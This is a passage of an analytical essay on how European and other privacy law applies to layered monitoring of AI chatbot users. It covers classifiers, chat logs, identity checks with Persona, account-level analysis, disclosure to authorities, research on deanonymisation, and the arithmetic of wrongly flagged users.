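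The Board also discussed companies that voluntarily look for illegal content in its draft guidelines of September 2025 on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms and other intermediaries. The Act fits rather awkwardly with a chatbot that writes its own answers, but the advice is still useful. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that such searches should generally rest on legitimate interests, include safeguards for accuracy and avoid automated decisions with legal effects. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Board's attention to error rates but warned of "lawful-basis inflation", in which companies invoke a legal basis for anything connected with the Act. The warning is also relevant to chatbot companies, which may be tempted to treat preventing misuse as sufficient justification for monitoring.

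Sensitive data is a bigger legal problem. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company needs more than a legitimate interest to process data about health, political opinions, religion or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots. It also needs a separate exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall under Article 9 even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly. An account summary may therefore create sensitive data if it implies an illness that no single message mentions.

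### One impact assessment or four

Article 35 requires a company to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out how the company will reduce them. A company that omits a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

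The main guidance is still the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor. It lists nine signs of high risk. Under this guidance, a service that shows two of them usually needs an assessment. The example service shows at least six: it scores people, monitors them systematically, handles highly personal data, operates on a large scale, combines datasets and can shut people out of a service.

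Article 35(1) adds that one assessment "may address a set of similar processing operations". The Working Party explains "similar" in terms of nature, scope, context, purpose and risk. One of its examples is a railway operator that covers the cameras in all its stations with a single assessment. This is meant to save work, because the cameras raise much the same issues. A monitoring stack differs because its layers do different things to the same person. One could argue that a passport check and a classifier are not similar, and that the sentence in Article 35(1) therefore does not cover them.

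That reading would not prevent a joint review. The GDPR defines processing as an operation or a *set* of operations, so a company can describe all its monitoring tools as one system for preventing misuse and assess them together. Recital 92, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, also allows for an assessment broader than a single project where that is sensible, for example when public bodies plan a common platform.

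It is less clear whether the law requires a joint review. Neither the Working Party nor the Board has required companies to cover every monitoring layer in one document. But it is difficult to complete four separate assessments properly without considering how the layers combine. In March 2026 the Board adopted a standard assessment form for public consultation. EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) asks companies to state what they left out of the assessment and why, whether they combine the data with other datasets, and whether the processing is the least intrusive option. It also asks them to identify risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", and its examples of threats include linking data.

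The nurse's four privacy officers would find this form hard to complete. Each would have to record that the assessment left out the other three layers, and "a colleague handles those" is a poor reason for leaving them out when the layers exchange data. Each would also have to mention the link between the nurse's name and her chats, even though no layer had malfunctioned.

On the best reading, Article 35 allows either one review of the whole stack or separate documents, but requires the company to assess the combined effects wherever the layers share data. The company should also have to assess these effects when it adds a layer, since the Working Party includes new data combinations among the changes that can alter the risk and make a fresh assessment necessary. This is the closest data protection law comes to the German prosecutor's duty to find out what other surveillance is under way,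 but it is a weaker duty because the company assesses itself and does not have to publish the result.

Oregon's privacy law has a similar provision that also uses the word "may". It allows one assessment for "a comparable set of processing operations" with a similar heightened risk, according to myctrl.tools' *Section 8(1)(c)*.

### A reform still under negotiation

The balance of interests may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing rules remained in force in the meantime.

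The disputed part is a new article on AI. noyb, the privacy campaign group founded by Max Schrems, says in *AI* (2026) that the member states' version would presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data "in the context of AI". The think tank CERRE is more favourable to writing such a basis into law. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts legitimate interest as a basis for training AI models among the "genuine gains" of the Commission's earlier proposal.

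Although monitoring is not training, its classifiers and account summaries also use AI. If noyb's reading is right, a company could argue that the presumption covers them too. Article 6(1)(f) would then be much less useful to the assessor, and the duties to minimise data and carry out impact assessments would matter more.

### Laws on particular layers

A company may say that the law requires a layer, and sometimes it does. The table lists the main examples, including referral to the authorities, which is a use of the layers rather than a layer.

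| Layer or use | Laws that require or encourage it | Laws that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | New York requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models suggests filtering inputs and outputs. | The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. |
| Conversation logs | US providers that report child sexual abuse material must preserve the reported content for a year. China requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. | The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. |
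| Identity verification | China requires real-name registration for many online services. | Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The GDPR treats biometric identification as sensitive. |
| Account-level analysis | China requires providers of generative AI to act against users whom they find breaking the law. | The GDPR gives people a right to object to profiling based on legitimate interests. |
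| Referral | US law requires reports of known child sexual abuse material. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety. | The GDPR requires a legal basis for each disclosure. |

China comes closest to requiring a whole monitoring stack. Most American and European requirements cover one kind of harm or service, and much of the monitoring on a general-purpose chatbot is the company's own choice. The Digital Services Act protects intermediaries that search for illegal content in good faith but does not impose a general duty to monitor, as Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* points out.

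Recent legal changes mostly favour more monitoring. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the 2026 revision of the EU's AI Act tightened restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This gives companies another reason to screen requests. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists *recognised* legitimate interests, including detecting crime, that a company can pursue without weighing them against the user's interests, though it must still show that the processing is necessary. American state privacy laws generally leave companies free to prevent fraud and other illegal activity. Legislators pass such rules one harm at a time, so an assessor who finds that a statute requires one layer of monitoring still has to ask why the company needs the others.

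### Users who agreed and could leave

There is good reason to hold AI companies to lighter duties than the police, but their monitoring still burdens users' privacy. Companies can point out that nobody has to use their chatbots, that users accept terms that mention monitoring, and that anyone who dislikes those terms can close the account. The bomber could not opt out of surveillance by the Federal Criminal Police Office, and no AI company can put its users in prison.

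Under the GDPR, users do not consent to monitoring just by accepting the terms, because consent must be free and specific. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, as a scammer would, so companies rely on legitimate interests instead. That basis depends on whether users would expect the monitoring, and a clause in the terms is weak evidence that they would. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and concluded that most users will never read the broad rights that the companies reserve. Only Gemini's interface included a warning that a reviewer might see what users typed.

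Christakis's comparison also weakens the claim that users can leave. All five companies reserved the right for humans to read conversations, so someone who objects to that gains little by switching between them. Temporary chat modes generally still allow some short-term storage to prevent abuse. Christakis compared published policies and interfaces, not internal practices, so the total burden could still differ considerably between services. A user can run an open model on their own computer, where no provider sees the chats, but that takes suitable hardware and some skill.

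Some people have little choice about using a chatbot. An employer may build one into the software its staff must use, or a university may require one for coursework. The Working Party classes employees as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse to have their data processed. The nurse's husband has even less say, since he appears in the file without ever having opened an account.

An assessor should therefore investigate whether users can leave. If a comparable service with lighter monitoring exists and most users could move to it without losing work or money, the burden on those who stay is smaller. The company should have to name that service. It should also count the users who came through an employer or a school, because the argument that users can leave does not apply to them.

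## Listing every layer a service runs

The four privacy officers in the nurse's case each knew one system well, but nobody had written down how the systems were connected. That is the assessor's first job. For every layer, the assessor answers seven questions:

1. What does the layer collect?
2. From whom?
3. What triggers it?
4. Who can see the result?
5. How long does the company keep it?
6. Where does the data go next?
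7. Which other layer can it set off?

Reviews of a single layer usually stop at retention, but one layer can trigger another without passing it any data. For example, when a classifier flags a chat, the chat may stay where it was in the log, but the company now keeps it for two years.

Suppose the assessor starts with the classifier on the example service. It scores all 200 million conversations a month, and each score is handled only by software unless it crosses a threshold. A high score can lead to human review, longer storage of the chat and a request for the user's passport. In the nurse's case, the officer in charge of classifiers mentioned only the human review.

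It also helps to convert retention periods into numbers of stored chats. If the example service keeps every chat for 30 days, its log holds about 200 million at any moment, nearly all of them innocent.

### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini keep

The table applies the seven questions to three consumer services. The entries for Claude and ChatGPT come mainly from the companies' policies and help pages, some of them in copies from ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents and compares versions. The entry for Gemini's chat log comes from Christakis and dates from February 2026. He did not compare classifiers or account-level analysis, so the table omits these for Gemini. The table also omits business customers and Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable, Mythos-class models. "Ask" marks a point the assessor needs to ask the company about.

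| Service and layer | What it collects, and from whom | Trigger | Who can see it | Kept for | Where it goes, or what it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: classifiers | Scores for chats, from all users | None needed | Software, then staff if a case escalates | Up to 7 years after a flag | Altered or blocked reply, longer storage, human review, training of safety models |
| Claude: chat log | Prompts, answers, files and data from connected apps, from all users | Every chat | Staff who investigate misuse | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years for training or feedback | Account summaries, referral, model training |
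| Claude: identity check | ID, selfie or video, face template and result, from selected users | Certain features, "platform integrity" checks, suspected misuse | Persona, and Anthropic through Persona's platform | Ask; 3 years at Persona for Korean residents | Continued access or a ban |
| Claude: account-level analysis | Summaries of many chats from one account | Ask | Reviewers | Ask | Ban, referral |
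| ChatGPT: classifiers | Scores for chats, from all users | None needed | Software, then trained reviewers | Ask | Human review |
| ChatGPT: chat log | Prompts, answers, files, images, audio and video, from all users | Every chat | Authorised staff and contractors | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Human review, referral, model training, adverts for some users |
| ChatGPT: age and identity checks | Age estimates for accounts; selfies from users who dispute them; identity data from some security researchers | Automatic estimate, appeal, or request for restricted features | Persona, for selfies; otherwise ask | Ask | Teenage or adult settings, extra access |
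| ChatGPT: account-level analysis | Behaviour over time and linked accounts | A flag | Trained reviewers | Ask | Ban on all the user's accounts, referral |
| Gemini: chat log | Chats, language, device type and location, from all users | Every chat | Human reviewers, after Google disconnects the chat from the account | Up to 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Safety work, model improvement |
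| Gemini: age check | Age estimates for Google accounts; ID or selfie from users who dispute them | Automatic estimate, then appeal | Ask | Ask | Settings for under-18s |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have 30 days to remove a chat after the user deletes it. This limit does not apply to chats that the user never deletes.

At Anthropic, the retention period also depends on whether users let the company train models on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* keeps the 30-day period for users who refuse. For those who allow it, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a form that no longer names them. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that users now have to change a setting to refuse. If a user clicks the thumbs-up button, Anthropic may also store the entire conversation as feedback, which it keeps for five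 years.

Before a reviewer reads a Gemini conversation, Google disconnects it from the user's account, which gives the user some protection. But even if the user later deletes the chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, and the user can't access or delete it. The assessor should record the disconnection as both a safeguard against exposure and an obstacle to deletion.

OpenAI's deletion rule has many exceptions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* notes special retention terms for banned accounts, and a separate ConductAtlas entry lists exceptions for legal obligations, fraud prevention, security, financial records and policy violations. Under its rules for government requests, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if an American authority makes a valid request, and for another 90 if the authority asks again (OpenAI, 2026). Lawsuits can also lead the company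 to keep data separately. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* describes data that the company set aside because of a newspaper's lawsuit and made accessible only to a small legal and security team. This data belongs in the inventory, even though it was not set aside to catch misuse, because it may contain chats that users think they have deleted.

Every entry needs a date. By October 2026 ConductAtlas had captured 20 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy and six of Anthropic's.

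### Who has to show a passport

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks" or as part of other safety measures. The user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems.

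Anthropic added the check to its privacy policy on 8 July. The new "Verification Data" category includes a template of the user's facial geometry, which the help page does not mention. The template is a set of measurements that software can compare with another picture of the same face. The change covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

It is unclear how many people face the identity check. The Miami Herald reports a post by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar saying that the check applies to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and that it lets them appeal. The published wording would allow much wider use. An inventory should list both the triggers that the policy permits and those that the company currently uses, since the company can switch between them without telling anyone. If Shihipar's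 description is complete, a flag triggers the check, and a user who was wrongly flagged must hand over a passport to appeal.

Retention is the largest gap. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic's policy gives no retention period for IDs, selfies or face templates. Roblox, another of Persona's customers, says it has users' images deleted immediately after processing. The one exception is for Korean residents, for whom Anthropic expanded its disclosures in September. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a machine-written summary, gives a three-year period for their data sent to Persona to detect fraud and abuse. Users elsewhere have to ask how long their data is kept.

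The help page has also changed. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) compares two earlier versions. In both, Anthropic states that Persona must delete the data in line with limits Anthropic has set. On the current page, Anthropic omits that sentence and promises that the data stays between the user, Anthropic and "our fraud prevention partners", where the earlier versions named only Persona. The contract with Persona may not have changed, but an assessor who copied the page in June would now have an outdated list of recipients.

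OpenAI's main check on ordinary users is an age prediction system, described in Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. The system predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies safeguards for teenagers. An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal by taking a selfie, which Persona checks. Because the prediction is about an account, the assessor should treat it as account-level analysis, even if the company classifies it as child safety. Otherwise the inventory will not show that the way a person uses ChatGPT can lead to a face scan.

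Google also estimates age. In 2025 it began using data such as searches and YouTube viewing to judge which American account holders were under 18. Adults can correct a mistake with an ID or a selfie. The estimate applies to the whole Google account, so an inventory limited to Gemini could easily miss it.

### The subpoena rule that Anthropic did not drop

The July policy also caused alarm about disclosure to the police. The policy texts do not support the claim in *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short news item, that Anthropic had replaced a requirement for a formal subpoena with a "good faith belief" standard. That would have been a major change to the last step before a user's prompt reaches the police.

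The version in force from January 2026 had no subpoena requirement. It let Anthropic disclose personal data to regulatory authorities in response to their requests or "to assist in investigations". It also let the company disclose data to third parties if it decided this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety, guard against fraud or enforce its rights. An Anthropic policy from some years earlier contains nearly the same clause.

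The July version names law enforcement expressly. Anthropic may now share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for any of four purposes:

- complying with the law or with an enforceable request;
- preventing serious harm to a person or to property;
- dealing with fraud or other illegal activity;
- enforcing its terms, or protecting the rights and safety of the company, its users or others.

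The new wording goes further than the old by covering harm to property and "other illegal activity", but its clause on regulators adds a test of necessity that the old one lacked. Anthropic's summary describes the change as added clarity, which slightly understates it, though both versions leave the decision to the company.

On a help page, Anthropic promises not to give user data to a government without valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant. It makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

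The help page's promise and the policy are compatible only if the promise covers just police requests, while the policy also covers what the company volunteers. On that reading, a detective who asks for a man's chats about a suspected fraud needs legal process, but Anthropic can send the detective the same chats unasked. An assessor should ask the company whether this reading is correct and which text prevails when the two conflict.

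OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In the United States, it requires a warrant or the equivalent before it gives authorities the content of chats, and at least a subpoena for other user data. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and it normally tells the user before disclosing anything. Its US privacy policy, as ConductAtlas summarises it, also gives it broad power to disclose data in good faith. ConductAtlas quotes comparable clauses from Meta and from Google's YouTube Kids. Anthropic's new wording is thus fairly typical of the industry, where such clauses are very permissive.

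### What a comparison of policies can find

Christakis's study is the best available model for an outsider building an inventory. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected the privacy policies, terms, help pages, settings screens and product announcements of the five services. He included help pages because privacy policies often omit the details that matter most in practice. Where the documents were vague or inconsistent, he recorded that as a finding instead of guessing.

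Christakis also asked each chatbot how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak from a chat to other users. All five began with reassurance and then recommended precautions, such as turning training off or using placeholder names. He did not treat these answers as facts about the companies, because chatbots make things up. The answers show only what users are told when they ask, and an assessor should use them only as evidence of that.

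He found that all the services allow some use of consumer chats for improvement by default, although DeepSeek's documents are unclear on how the setting works. If ChatGPT or Grok users who have opted out of training click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the whole conversation can be used for training anyway. The companies say that only a limited group of authorised people reads chats, but they rarely explain why a particular chat is selected. Google gave a retention period for reviewed chats, and Anthropic gave one for flagged chats. OpenAI, xAI (which makes Grok) and DeepSeek gave no separate period for chats that humans had reviewed.

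Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before review. Christakis considers this useful but incomplete, because people put names and other recognisable details in the chat itself.

However, comparing policies can't establish whether the staff of a company that reserves the right to read chats read ten a month or ten million, or whether Google really deletes a reviewed chat after three years. Christakis acknowledged this limit. He also excluded business accounts, voice conversations and users under 18, which meant leaving out age checks, and he left disclosure to governments for a second study. He finished two months before Anthropic began asking for IDs, so his tables are much stronger on logs and human review than on identity.

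Some of the missing information would be easy to produce. Christakis recommends that, where feasible, companies tell users when a chat goes to human review or give them a log of the kinds of access to it. A regulator could demand the totals from such a log and enter the numbers of people and chats in the column on who sees what.

### Where inventories go wrong

Companies sometimes announce a layer only on a help page. An assessor who read only Anthropic's privacy policy in May 2026 would have missed the identity check, which had started in April. Relying on the help page alone is also risky. Anthropic says there that it uses verification data only to confirm who the user is, but its July privacy policy also lists this data among the types it uses to investigate abuse and security problems. The safest course is to read both and then ask the engineers to list every system that can read a chat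 or restrict an account, whatever the company calls it.

Another common mistake is to list only the data on the company's own servers. A search of Anthropic's systems would find no passport images, because Persona holds them. Persona also checks selfies for ChatGPT, but if each company's inventory listed it only as "a contractor", a reader couldn't tell that the two competitors share a vendor for face checks. Cloud platforms raise the same issue. Christakis cites an analysis by the VPN company NordVPN that identified at least six kinds of people or systems with potential access to ChatGPT conversations, including Microsoft, whose Azure cloud provides infrastructure. The assessor also has to ask who supplies data, since Anthropic's July policy allows it to receive personal data from business partners for purposes that include preventing abuse.

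A service can keep scores longer than the text they describe. If the example service adopted Anthropic's limits in full and flagged the same number of chats every month, it would eventually hold seven years of scores but only two years of flagged text. Five of every seven scores would then refer to a chat that nobody could still read. A user contesting an old flag could not point to what she had written.

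Christakis explains that keeping the scores makes it possible to see whether a classifier is raising flags more or less often than it used to. Monthly totals would probably be enough for that. The assessor should find out whether old scores still include an account identifier and, if so, who consults them.

Finally, an inventory can mix commercial uses with safety uses. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists personalising the service and monitoring content to prevent misuse as separate purposes, but both can draw on the same chats. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users of its Free and Go plans. It personalises the adverts by default, partly using past chats if the user has memory switched on. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety to improve its detection of harmful content or for safety research, even if the user has refused training. It removes the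 user's ID first, but can restore the link if it needs to enforce its rules.

The assessor should therefore give each purpose its own line, with its own retention period and list of readers. This can help the company as well as the user, because most people want to return to their old chats, and when a company stores chats for that reason, safety doesn't account for the whole burden of storage. Monitoring accounts for the extra readers, the scores and the copies kept after the user deletes a chat.

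## Working out what the layers reveal in combination

After completing the inventory, the assessor examines each pair of layers to identify effects on a user that neither layer has alone. The four layers make six pairs, and the layers in a pair can interact in four ways.

### How two layers interact

The risks from two layers may simply *add up*. Suppose a company stores the nurse's chats and her passport scan separately, and nobody can connect them. Someone who steals the scan could open a bank account in her name, and someone who steals the chats could read about her marriage without knowing who she is.

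The layers *multiply* when the company attaches the verified name to the stored log. Every old chat is then linked to a named person, and every new chat adds to what the company knows about her. This happens even if neither layer collects anything extra. If either the name or the log is missing, this part of the burden disappears.

One layer can also at least partly replace another. A better classifier sends fewer innocent chats to reviewers, so staff have less to read. The company should get credit for this only if staff read fewer chats overall, because it could use the reviewers' free hours to lower the threshold for review and examine milder cases. The assessor should ask how many chats staff read each month before and after the change.

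Finally, one layer can *trigger* another, as when a flag leads to an identity check. A trigger often causes multiplication too. If flagged users have to show a passport, the company obtains verified names for the accounts whose chats it keeps longest, including those it flagged by mistake.

Some effects appear only when three layers are combined. The report that names the nurse, for example, depends on the log, account-level analysis and the identity check. An assessor who examined only pairs of layers could miss it, so the last step is to follow each kind of data through the inventory until nobody passes it on.

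### The arithmetic of singling out

A log can identify someone without containing their name. The usual unit of identifying information is the *bit*, the amount provided by a fact that cuts a crowd in half. A fact true of a share *p* of the crowd provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fact that provides *b* bits divides the crowd by 2ᵇ.

Suppose a stranger gets hold of some of the nurse's chats from the example service, without the account label. The chats reveal her city, her job and her divorce. If one account in 256 belongs to someone in that city, the city is worth 8 bits and leaves about 39,000 of the 10 million accounts. If one in 128 belongs to a nurse (7 bits), about 305 remain. If one in 64 belongs to someone getting divorced (6 bits), about 5 remain:

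10,000,000 ÷ 2^(8+7+6) = 10,000,000 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 4.8

Singling out one account in 10 million takes slightly more than 23 bits, so the stranger is about two bits short. Knowing how many children she has might be enough. An identity check removes the remaining doubt because it supplies her name.

This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, and they often aren't. For example, the stranger might know about her questions on drug doses rather than the divorce. Perhaps one account in 64 includes such questions, but among nurses it may be one in two. Once the stranger knows her job, the questions add 1 bit of information instead of 6, and about 153 accounts remain instead of 5. The calculation can also overestimate how many people match both her city and her job, if few nurses can afford to live there.

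The arithmetic also assumes that every fact is true. If the nurse was asking about a divorce on her sister's behalf, the stranger will discard the right account. But being one of five is poor protection if all five accounts mention a husband who drinks, because anyone who knows that the nurse is among them has learned about her husband without finding her account.

Real data shows the same accumulation. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) matched people's posts in Reddit's largest film forum with their posts in smaller film forums, using only the films they discussed. The method found 3.1% of the matches when a person had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% when they had mentioned ten or more. In both cases, nine out of ten proposed matches were correct.

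### Naming the writer of an unnamed text

Identifying the author of an anonymous text used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people. Language models have made it cheap. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 incorrectly, for one to four dollars per person. These users had never tried to hide, so people who use a pseudonym carefully would be harder to identify.

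Newer models can sometimes do this from a single text without any search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested models on 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The risk depends heavily on how much the writer has published, so a professor with a long list of papers has more reason to worry than a nurse who has published nothing. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named the author of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

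The nurse's provider doesn't need her publications, however, because it has her earlier chats. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how much such chats would help a provider identify users. They imagined that users with known histories had switched to a service that strips out names and internet addresses before passing prompts to the provider. The researchers turned each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for the most similar conversation in the known histories.

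Among about 30 programmers, this method linked at least one unnamed conversation to the right person for 50–75% of them. In a much larger collection of general chats, it worked for up to 10% of users. In both tests, the method was allowed to wrongly match 10% of the people who had no known history. This makes the attack weak for general chats. If 1,000 users had a history and 1,000 did not, the provider would correctly link at most about 100 people and wrongly link about 100 others. Still, the tests used short chats and a fairly simple method, and using software to disguise the prompts' style made little difference. Older histories were less useful for linking people, which is a reason to delete them.

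When Google disconnects a chat from the account before a reviewer reads it, the reviewer probably won't recognise the writer, but someone who can run software over the whole log has a better chance. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers correctly picked the author of an anonymous paper from a set of candidates 11% of the time, and language models did so 42% of the time.

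Removing names from the text gives limited protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews about real people who had web pages, and the best models with web search named 47–48% of the subjects. When the researchers masked names, places and similar details in a sample of the interviews that models had solved, at least one model still named the person in 85.3% of them. Real interviews were much harder to match to people, or at least the matches were much harder to check. Of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, Wen and Li could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so the true rate could be higher.

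### What a chat history discloses

Most chats are harmless individually, so a reviewer who samples them one by one will be less concerned than one who reads the same chats sorted by person.

ChatGPT's memory feature is a good example. It saves short notes about a user to personalise later answers, but it condenses chats in much the same way as account-level analysis. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) draws on chat histories from 80 volunteers who had used their GDPR right to a copy of their data. Of these volunteers, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. Only 7% of the entries contained data that is sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR, but 54% of the participants had at least one such entry.

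Users had explicitly asked for about 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. About 52% of all entries recorded something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure. These percentages are approximate. The researchers used a language model to label the entries, and in a check of 100, its personal data labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time. They detected requests by searching for words like "remember", so they may have missed some. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall result.

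Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied far more people. They collected 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal health information in about 21%, including diets, exercise routines and ages mentioned in medical questions. They rated only 3.6% of the conversations as a high privacy risk, for example because the user named a hospital or described a stigmatised condition. But that averages about six conversations per user, all stored under that user's account.

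*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which the researchers correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from just one chat. This was their most extreme case, so an assessor should treat it as an upper limit rather than a typical result.

Outside trackers on a chatbot's website can link a user's name to their chats in ways the safety team never planned. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. Of these, 21 passed conversation titles to outside companies that track visitors for advertising or analytics, and nine passed on the full text of prompts. A chatbot usually writes the title from the user's question, so a title like "Divorce and shared mortgage" already reveals a lot. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts,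 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. These trackers are not monitoring layers, but the assessor should know about them because they can undo the company's efforts to keep names and chats apart.

### When someone else gets the record

A combined record does more damage than its parts if it leaks. A breach at KomikoAI, a service for generating comics, exposed a million email addresses along with names and prompts. Have I Been Pwned's *KomikoAI Data Breach* notes that anyone with the data can match individual prompts to addresses. Two AI girlfriend apps leaked more than 43 million messages but, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*, no names or email addresses. Those users were better off, though not safe, because the data included their IP addresses and device details.

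Courts and police can also demand the record. The table shows how many requests governments have made. "Account data" means details such as a name or an email address, and "content" means prompts and answers.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
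| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

These are tiny numbers for services of this size, but requests to OpenAI for both account data and content grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. Identity checks make the requests for account data more useful. A subpoena for account data may not identify someone who signed up with a throwaway email address, but it could produce a legal name once the company has verified that person's passport.

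Companies should decide in advance how to classify account summaries. Anthropic's definitions don't make clear whether a summary of three months of chats counts as content or account data. Such a summary can reveal as much as the chats themselves, so Anthropic should commit to releasing it only on a warrant.

Opponents in civil cases may also want the record. OpenAI published a procedure for civil subpoenas in April 2026. That February, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a person's exchanges with an AI tool (Orrick, *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged*, 2026). *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy whose questions about his father appeared in court filings. The Washington Post found a dozen court cases that cited chatbot transcripts. However, the Daily Herald's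 *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that many of the transcripts came from users' own devices rather than company logs, so an assessor should not attribute those disclosures to the monitoring stack.

The company itself can reuse the record without a theft or court order. Once it has a named summary of each account, it can find every user who is getting divorced with almost no effort, whether to catch fraud or to sell legal services. Purpose limitation still applies in Europe, but the effort of searching is no longer a practical obstacle.

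### What the usual safeguards achieve

Companies normally answer these worries with access limits, separate storage and deletion, which reduce different risks.

Access limits protect files from curious employees and make a stolen staff password less useful. They offer little protection against a warrant, because the company can still open the files and has to hand over what the warrant covers.

Storing names and chats separately mainly helps against thieves. Suppose any one database has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If the names and chats share a database, there is a 1% chance of losing both. If they are in two databases that leak independently, that chance falls to 0.01%, although the chance that at least one leaks rises to almost 2%. This is usually a good trade, because the worst harm comes from the combination. The protection fails if one administrator's password opens both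 databases, or if the chats contain enough facts to identify the writer anyway. A court can also order the company to search both.

Deletion helps against all of these risks, since nobody can steal, demand or reuse deleted data. Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses, has received 458 binding orders to identify users since 2017. CyberInsider reports that the service disclosed no user information in response, because it doesn't keep the necessary logs. An AI company that looks for patterns over several weeks has to keep some logs, and a preservation request can suspend deletion for particular accounts. The company can still delete logs sooner, but it has to delete the account summary along with the chats, or the most revealing part of the log will remain.

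## Counting people who are wrongly flagged

Error rates for classifiers usually refer to single messages or conversations. But a person has many conversations, and the classifier can make a mistake on each one. Suppose the classifier on the example service wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. At that rate, it would flag about a fifth of innocent users at least once within a year.

### From conversations to people

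If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent conversations, the chance that it leaves all *n* of a user's conversations alone is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that it flags at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

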